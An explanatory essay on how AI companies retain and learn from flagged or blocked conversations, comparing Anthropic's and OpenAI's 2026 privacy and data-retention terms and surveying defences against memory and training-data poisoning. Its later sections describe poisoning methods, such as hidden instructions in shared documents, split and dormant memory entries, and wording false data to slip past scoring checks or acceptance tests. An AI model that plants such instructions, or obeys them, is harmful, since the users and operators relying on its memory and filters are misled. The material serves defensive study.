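The wording of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has changed several times. An archived version from before the switch is available, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, compares the January 2026 version with the one in force since 8 July 2026.

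| | Before the 2025 switch | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Training only if the user opts in | Training unless the user opts out | Training unless the user opts out |
| Purpose of using flagged conversations | Detecting violations and enforcing the usage policy | Detecting harmful content, enforcing policies or advancing AI safety research | Same as January |
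| What can lead to a flag | A possible violation of the usage policy | A possible violation of the usage policy | Harmful content, or a possible violation of any of Anthropic's policies |
| When Anthropic may link the text to the user again | To enforce the usage policy | To enforce the usage policy | To enforce the usage policy or the terms of service |

The July change to the grounds for flagging may make little difference in practice, since most harmful content probably broke the usage policy already. The addition of AI safety research is more significant, because such research can cover much more than catching people who break the rules.

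A user could easily miss the exception. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises the July changes without mentioning the new wording on flags, and says that users control whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models. The retention page likewise says that Anthropic will not use users' conversations for future training if they turn the training setting off. Neither statement mentions flagged conversations.

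Before training on flagged text, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID. This gives limited protection, because Anthropic can reconnect the two to enforce its rules, and the text itself may identify the user.

The policy allows Anthropic to train safety filters on flagged conversations. It also allows the company to train "generative" models for trust and safety work. Such a model could, for example, write variations of a jailbreak for training a filter, as in Rapid Response.

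It is less clear whether flagged conversations can also change Claude's weights. The opt-out exception refers to "model improvement", which could include training Claude to refuse more accurately. A similar clause, which ConductAtlas lists under Anthropic's API terms, uses the phrase "model training". An earlier training notice from Anthropic also listed flagged conversations among its data sources. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trains Claude on the flagged conversations of people who opted out. But someone who accepts that their conversation may improve a filter might still object if it also influenced the assistant that everyone uses.

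OpenAI also lets users opt out of training, and the passage offering this choice has no exception for flagged conversations. But OpenAI separately reserves the right to monitor any content to prevent misuse. It could treat training a filter as part of that work, not as the training users opted out of.

A company's policy shows what it may do with flagged conversations, but not whether using them has improved a filter. The best evidence of improvement comes from the security company Sangfor. But its updates began with threats that the filter had missed, so they don't show what a company gains from training on conversations it blocked.

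### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Business customers have different terms. Many had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company discards prompts and answers after processing them. A bank or law firm may need this because it has promised its clients that no other company will store their information.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering the arrangement for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together.

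By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to TechFeed's summary of a CNBC report, Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and specifically ruled out uses such as model training.

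Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which the company acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

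On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that checking each interaction separately was no longer enough. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they might indicate a planned attack.

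According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and only the customer has the keys.
2. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity.
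4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and may choose to share the conversation as evidence.

OpenAI said it did not require customers to let it keep their data because this would conflict with many organisations' security obligations. It also promised not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in. One exception to the privacy rules is for images that may show child sexual abuse. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so it keeps flagged images and its staff review them.

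OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August. It planned to start a wider rollout in September and publish a technical white paper.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company still said it needed to compare activity across time and accounts, partly because criminals use customers' stolen login details for attacks, but it now accepted that the customer could hold the data. Automated systems would examine a rolling window of traffic in the customer's cloud storage and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic also said it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would.

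Anthropic said it developed the design with more than 100 customers. Many of them wanted their own employees to review flags, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable with zero data retention.

Anthropic released a first version in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) called the release a public beta. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft's Foundry.

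| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The customer |
| Who can read flagged text | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff, except for images that OpenAI must review | The customer's staff |
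| Training on the text | Only with the customer's permission | Only if the customer opts in | None, for models or classifiers |
| Progress | In force since June 2026 | In testing in August 2026 | Public beta since November 2026 |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists the 30-day rule as the default for the company's most capable models, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The temporary return to zero data retention is only for eligible customers, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

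### What changes when the customer holds the data

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load it into their existing threat-tracking software, then look up the conversation in their own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's managed service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

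Customers also take on more of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company's security team now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious activity, but the travel company might have nobody who could tell whether an alert about its agent was a real attack.

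The arrangement also reduces what Anthropic can learn. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. Suppose a bank's security team asks Claude to test the bank's own systems and a classifier flags the work as an attack. The bank's reviewer can clear the alert, but Anthropic doesn't get a training example to help its classifier avoid the same mistake at another bank.

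Flagged consumer conversations, by contrast, can go into the filters' training data. Filters trained mostly on these conversations might work less well on business traffic, which contains different kinds of requests. Business customers could reduce the problem by choosing to share some of the filters' mistakes, but these would not be a random sample.

### The privacy objection

The main objection to the exception for flagged conversations is that it overrides the user's choice. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic alone defines when training can go ahead without the user's consent, and suggests that this may need review under European and Californian privacy law.

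The exception is also likely to affect sensitive conversations more than ordinary ones. A harm classifier will flag questions about suicide, drugs or violence, including those from people worried about themselves or a relative. These are the conversations many people would least want a company to keep or reuse.

Some of the people the classifier flags will have done nothing wrong, and they may outnumber those who have, as in the example of one million requests. Their conversations could still be kept beyond the usual 30 days and used for training even if they had opted out.

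A flag may also lead to a request for more personal data. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic may ask a user to verify their age or identity, which can involve an identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* links these checks to flagged accounts. A user flagged by mistake could therefore have to hand over data more sensitive than the original conversation.

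If OpenAI's system wrongly flags a business customer such as a law firm, the firm can appeal. The conversation itself would be the most convincing evidence, but sharing it might breach a client's confidentiality.

AI companies reply, with good reason, that some misuse is visible only across several sessions. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. Someone who saw only one of those sessions could have missed the larger operation.

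The size of the benefit is less certain. In simulated traffic, Brown and colleagues' monitor, which compared sessions, caught moderately more attacks split across sessions than one that judged each conversation alone. The improvement is useful, but the simpler monitor still caught most of what the other one did.

The reply justifies keeping conversations for some time, but not every other use of them. Comparing last week's requests with today's doesn't require training a model on them or keeping two years of text, although a long investigation might need text that old. Training a filter needs a separate justification, which is that real examples help the filter recognise later attacks.

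The reply also doesn't show that the AI company has to hold the data. In June, Anthropic said it was storing customers' conversations because it needed to compare requests, but in September it announced a system that compares them in the customer's storage. The two systems might not work equally well, since Anthropic's reviewers can compare flags from many customers, while reviewers at a customer such as a bank see only the bank's flags. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives detection rates, so customers can't tell how much safety they lose, if any, by keeping the data themselves.

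It's also unclear why 30 days is the right period, since Anthropic argues only that it has to store data for "a meaningful period of time". If an attacker spread the steps of an attack over two months, the early steps could be deleted before the last ones took place, unless a system flagged one of them and Anthropic kept it for longer. A shorter period would expose less data but make it easier to avoid detection this way.

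### What outsiders can't verify

Consumers can't verify most of this. Anthropic's retention page doesn't give the number of conversations its systems flag or the share they flag by mistake. It also doesn't describe a way for users to find out whether their conversation was flagged. Without knowing that, a user can't tell which retention period applies or whether the training opt-out still protects them.

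Users also can't check whether Anthropic has used a flagged conversation to train only a filter or Claude as well. Anthropic acknowledges that deleting a conversation doesn't remove it from models already trained on it or from training runs in progress.

Business customers can check more of what happens to their data. Under the 30-day rule, eligible organisations can use their own encryption keys and receive logs of who accessed their data. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, they can set the access rules for their own storage and record each time the monitoring system reads from it.

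But an access log doesn't show what a system does with the text after reading it. A customer could confirm that the monitor opened a conversation at a certain time, but not that it sent out only an alert. Anthropic's help page on the 30-day rule at first referred readers to a technical white paper on its privacy controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details of OpenAI's own system were not public when the company previewed it in August. A technical paper lets experts look for flaws in a design, but only an inspection of the running system could confirm that the company follows the design.

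## Which safeguards make learning from blocked interactions safer?

A company that decides to learn from blocked interactions can put checks between the block and whatever learns from it. One sequence has seven steps, each meant to prevent a different failure:

1. Hold blocked items in a separate store, so that an agent can't retrieve them by accident.
2. Record where each part came from, so that nobody mistakes a stranger's words for the customer's.
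3. Extract a few fixed fields instead of keeping free text, so that hidden instructions don't travel with the useful facts.
4. Limit how much one account or website can contribute, so that an attacker can't succeed through volume.
5. Have people check a sample, so that the filter's mistakes don't become lessons.
6. Test each update on known harmless and harmful cases before accepting it.
7. Keep the ability to undo an update, because some bad ones will pass the test.

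The steps can protect persistent memory, a safety filter or the main model. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies of agents' memories and small classifiers, and none of the experiments below tests the whole sequence.

### A separate store with a record of origin

A quarantined item is stored where neither the assistant nor the training software can read it. Permissions should enforce this, rather than a note asking the agent to ignore the item. For AI memory in general, Microsoft's June 2026 guidance also recommends that ordinary software control which memories an agent can reach, because a model may not follow its instructions. Each blocked item also needs an expiry date so that the quarantine doesn't become a permanent archive of customers' messages.

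The guidance also advises saving only memories that reflect what the user legitimately wanted and carry a record of their source. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and nothing happens at first. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. If the system had recorded that the instructions came from a document, that record would have been a reason to distrust them in a later check.

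In the travel example, the customer's message, the page and the filter's verdict each need a separate label. A summary that draws on both the message and the page should carry the page's lower trust level, and so should any later entry copied from that summary.

Microsoft recommends checking memories again when the system retrieves them, because an entry that was safe when stored may have become outdated or been tampered with. It also wants users to be able to review, edit and delete what an assistant remembers. The company gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop. It describes full tracing of a memory, from its source to its effect on later answers, as a goal.

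A record of origin shows who could have written something, but not whether it is true. The false airline phone numbers that scammers planted on government websites would have passed a check that accepted anything from those sites.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

The company could keep only the address of the fraudster's page, the type of trick, the phone number and the date. If the phone number field accepts only digits, it can't contain an instruction, though the number can still be false.

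Some fields are harder for an attacker to manipulate than others. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested a poisoning attack called StingRay on several classifiers. It succeeded 50% of the time against a detector of malicious phone apps, where the attacker could add whole apps to the training data. It succeeded only 6% of the time against a system that predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, where the attacker could post on Twitter but couldn't alter the vulnerability databases that the system also used. The travel company should therefore prefer facts its own software can check, such as whether the airline's official site lists the number, over claims on the page itself.

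In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) used fixed fields to decide what an agent may remember. They hid false information in emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, five types of agent stored it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

In one setting of their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four fields. Software then calculates

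usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. Type is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact information. Origin is 1.0 for something the user stated and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

Suppose the travel company treats the fraudster's page like an untrusted email. An entry that tells the agent to always give customers the page's phone number is an instruction, so its vulnerability is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. An entry that only lists that number as the airline's support line is contact information, with a vulnerability of 0.08. If the language model rates this entry as essential but gives it a trust score of zero, its usefulness is 0.6, and the software saves the false number.

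This setting let most attacks through, including 70–84% of those worded as facts or polite requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest setting uses seven scores and rejects outright any memory that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second language model then looks for signs that the memory's text manipulated the first model. It receives only the scores and information about the source, so the attacker's text can't reach it directly.

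The strictest setting admitted an average of 15% of attacks with three of the four models, but 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. After Torres and colleagues added a second check at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour with the three stronger models, and 20% did with Llama. The agents remained almost as useful. But the researchers chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew the rules. Such an attacker could repeat the calculation above and word the false number as a contact detail.

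### Limits on each source

Limiting how many examples each account can contribute is most important for training, where the number of poisoned examples can matter more than the proportion of the data they make up. Suppose an attack on the filter needs 250 examples. If the company accepts at most five a month from any account, an attacker needs 50 accounts to finish within a month. The limit also discards examples from honest customers who use the service heavily, so it works better as a cap on training data than on what analysts can read.

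In the travel example, the limit would have to apply to websites instead, and websites are easy to create. The company could also group pages by the phone number they promote, because it is harder for the fraudster to staff a thousand phone lines than to reword a page a thousand times.

### Attacks that look harmless one entry at a time

Most checks judge one proposed memory at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how well this works against three kinds of memory poisoning:

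- Direct: a single entry is false, such as one giving an attacker's address as a company's new server.
- Combined: several entries each look reasonable but mislead the agent together. One might mention that there are two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third its address.
- Dormant: an entry has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as an instruction to copy an outsider in on the month-end financial report.

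The benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases. The researchers ran it on ten models and three types of memory. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched what the attacker wanted and the percentage that were correct when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Combined | Dormant | All attacks | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 94.4 |
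| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| Check for consistency before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 93.7 |
| Have a language model judge each entry before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 93.8 |
| Several defences together | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 93.8 |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only a little over half of the combined ones. It judged each entry separately, and the individual entries in a combined attack often had nothing wrong with them. Favouring reliable sources at retrieval did better against combined attacks, which fail unless the agent retrieves every piece, but it hardly affected the other two kinds. The defences cover different weaknesses, and using several together worked best.

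Planted text did more damage when it arrived through a tool or another agent than when it came from the user, which also supports recording where text came from. Memories that broke text into separate facts were harder to corrupt than those that stored it whole, which supports storing fields.

Quarantining blocked items does not fully protect against combined attacks, which are split across several items. If the filter blocks the third piece, the first two may already be in the agent's memory. The company then has a reason to search that memory for earlier entries from the same source, which it can do only if it recorded where each entry came from.

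### What the checks cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a memory check mostly handles material it should leave alone. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of memory defences on conversations without any attacks. The agent read the first 150 messages of each of five conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each defence three times.

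| Defence | Share of items wrongly withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases before saving | 0% | 0% |
| Check the origin before saving | 0% | 0% |
| Have a language model check each message before saving | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Have a language model check each memory at retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% before saving, 1.3% at retrieval | 4.5% |

The origin check appeared to have no downside only because the conversations didn't record where messages came from, so the software treated every message as the user's own. In a real agent that reads web pages and email, a strict origin check would also block useful material.

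None of the defences measurably reduced the agent's accuracy, although a drop of one or two percentage points could have gone undetected. A badly chosen check can reduce accuracy much more. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a filter that rejected improbable text cut correct answers on ordinary tasks from 94% to 61%, and most attacks still worked.

The accuracy figures also didn't reflect many of the retrieval check's mistakes. The check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator, who didn't know how the agent had answered, read 50 of the withheld memories. After Bhowmik settled four uncertain cases, only two of the 50 decisions had any justification in the memory's content. The check had removed something relevant to the question in 26 cases, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of them.

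This is a good argument for having people read a sample of what a check withholds. A company that measured only accuracy would have concluded that the retrieval check did no harm. A random sample, as in the audits of blocked requests, would also let the company estimate the error rate.

Bhowmik suggests the errors may have occurred because the retrieval check judged a short extracted memory without the question or the message it came from, and could withhold the same memory each time the agent retrieved it. Giving the check the question and the original message might help, though Bhowmik didn't test this and it would use more tokens.

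### Testing an update before accepting it

A check on individual entries can miss what they do to a system that learns from them. The company can instead measure the effect directly by training a trial version. Nelson and colleagues did this for the spam filter SpamBayes with a defence called Reject on Negative Impact. To decide whether a new message is safe to train on, the software:

1. draws 20 messages at random for training and 50 others for testing
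2. trains one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one
3. counts how many fewer legitimate test messages the second filter recognises
4. repeats this five times with fresh draws and averages the results
5. rejects the new message if the average loss is too large.

Every message from the broad attack, which stuffed spam with dictionary words, caused an average loss of at least 6.8 legitimate messages. No ordinary spam message caused an average loss of more than 4.4, so a limit of 5.6 would have separated all of these attack messages from the ordinary spam. Small training sets help because the effect of one message can be visible among 20 but would be hard to measure among 10,000.

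The defence failed against attacks on a particular future email because that email wasn't in the test set. A company can partly correct for this by testing each subject that matters to it separately. The travel company's test should include genuine airline pages that announce new phone numbers. If a retrained filter blocks none of 300 such pages, its true rate of wrongful blocks on pages like them is probably below 1%, since a filter with a 1% rate would block none of them only about 5% of the time.

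Poisoned data can also pass the test if each item does little harm alone. StingRay used an average of 77 apps against the malware detector, and each borrowed only about ten features from the malicious app the attacker wanted to protect. Reject on Negative Impact found none of the planted apps in the 97 successful attacks it could process. A version that measured harm to the attacker's target instead of general accuracy undid only 15% of those attacks.

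Suppose the travel company rejects any page that raises the suspicion score of a genuine airline page by more than five points. A fraudster submits 40 pages that each raise it by two points. Every page passes, but if the effects add up, the score rises by 80. To catch this, the company has to test the whole batch, and preferably also each group of pages from related sources.

An attacker can spread the damage over time too. Suppose the company accepts an update if wrongful blocks rise by no more than 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who causes a rise of 0.15 points each week would pass every test, yet wrongful blocks would be three points higher after 20 weeks. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with last week's, would reveal the cumulative rise.

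The test can also reject honest data that is unusual. In the travel example, reports from customers of one small airline might fail a test built around the large airlines. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied the test to a system in which many devices help train a shared model to recognise handwritten digits. The test set contained an even mix of digits, so the test flagged honest devices with less varied data. The test also wasn't enough to stop an attacker who controlled many devices.

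Training a separate model for every candidate soon becomes impractical. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* estimates that doing this for its image classifier would have meant training more than 50,000 classifiers. A company whose filter is a language model would have to test candidates in batches instead of one at a time.

Removing data that looks out of place before training can fail to stop deliberate poisoning. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) designed poisoned data to get past several common filtering methods. Poisoning 3% of the training data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

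To protect the test set, the company should have people rather than the old filter label the cases, and it should add new traffic only after review. It should also change one thing at a time. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss in accuracy to the retrieval check, but about two thirds of that loss came from using a different language model in the comparison.

### What a certified bound guarantees

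Acceptance tests cover only the attacks and subjects that someone thought to include. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, no attacker can do more than a set amount of damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived such bounds for systems that learn from one example at a time, even if the attacker watches the system learn and adjusts the attack in response.

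Let θ be what the system has learned so far and z the next example. The system updates itself by a fixed rule:

θ′ = F(θ, z)

With probability ε, the attacker chooses z from a set of permitted values. Otherwise z is an honest example. If ℓ(θ) is the damage when the system is in state θ, the long-run average damage is at most

max over θ and the attacker's choice of z: E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

for any function λ. E is the expected value after the next update, taking both honest and poisoned examples into account. The function λ works like a running balance. Over a long period its rises and falls cancel out, which leaves only the average damage. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, and a good choice gives a tight one.

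For a simple case, suppose the travel company keeps a single suspicion score θ for pages about one airline. Each new piece of evidence z is between −1 and 1, honest evidence averages zero, and attackers supply 2% of it. The company updates the score by

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

where η sets how quickly the score changes. The attackers want a high score, so the damage is ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression in the bound becomes

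[(1 − η)θ + ηεz]/η + θ − θ/η = εz

Since z can't exceed 1 and ε is 0.02, the attackers can't push the long-run average score above 0.02, no matter how they time their evidence.

The guarantee holds only if both the attackers' share of the evidence and the effect of each piece are limited. If the attackers open enough accounts to supply 20% of the evidence, the bound rises to 0.2. A contribution limit helps keep their share below the level the proof assumes, but the proof can't establish that it is.

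Bose and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the damage that poisoned data can do to estimates of averages and to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to reach a decision. In tests on pairs of image types, with 1–5% of the data poisoned, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the bound.

Bose and colleagues' closest example to a chatbot was a model that scored how helpful or correct an answer was. BERT, an older language model, converted each request and answer into a list of numbers, and the scoring model learned one weight for each number while BERT stayed unchanged. Training an assistant on its conversations changes billions of weights that affect one another in complicated ways, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

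The bound also covers average damage and assumes that honest data keeps the same pattern over time. A language model can learn to behave normally except when a rare phrase appears, and this might barely change the average. For now, a company could more realistically seek such a guarantee for a small part of its system, such as a linear safety classifier that uses features from a fixed model.

### Undoing an update

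For a safety filter, undoing an update can be as simple as switching back to the previous version. The company should also keep a list of the examples used to train each version, because otherwise the next round of training could include the same poisoned examples.

For persistent memory, deleting the right entries can work well. When planted entries had corrupted an answer, Gao and colleagues reran the request without those entries. The answer became clean in 95.7% of direct attacks, 88.9% of combined ones and 92.2% of dormant ones. But the researchers knew which entries they had planted, while a company would have to find them, including any copies the agent had made.

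Deleting an entry also doesn't restore the memory to what it would have been without that entry. When one of Bhowmik's checks blocked a single message in a conversation, the agent extracted different memories from later messages. In that conversation, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. To undo the effects more fully, a company could restore a copy of the memory from before the attack and reprocess the later sessions without the bad source. It would need to keep both the old copy and those sessions, which may conflict with a promise to delete customers' data after 30 days.

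### What happens to the fraudster's page

When the filter blocks the page with the false support number, the travel company could divide the material like this:

| Material | What the company keeps | What it discards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | The message, in the current conversation, so that the agent can still help | The copy in the blocked trace | An automatic rule |
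| The page | Its address and text, in quarantine | All of it after 30 days, unless an analyst confirms the attack | An analyst |
| The false number | A digits-only entry in the filter's safety memory | Any mention in the agent's own memory | An analyst, after checking the company's real number |
| Earlier memories from the same site | Nothing, if the attack is confirmed | The entries and any copies | Software finds them and an analyst approves the deletion |
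| Training data for the main model | Nothing | The whole trace | Company policy |

If the analyst finds that the page is genuine, the agent can use it, and the company can add it to the harmless cases in its acceptance test to help prevent similar mistakes.

If the page is fraudulent, an engineer could retrain the filter on it and on reworded versions of it. Suppose the new filter catches 58 of 60 reworded versions that weren't in its training data, but blocks nine of the 300 genuine airline pages. The current filter blocks one. The engineer rejects the update, adds other genuine pages about changed phone numbers to the training data, and tries again. The 300 test pages have to stay out of training, or the filter could pass by memorising them.

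When a version passes, the company can first run it alongside the current filter and record its decisions without acting on them. The analyst reads a random sample of the cases where the two disagree. The engineer then switches to the new version and keeps the old one ready in case the new one stops the agent from opening a particular airline's website.
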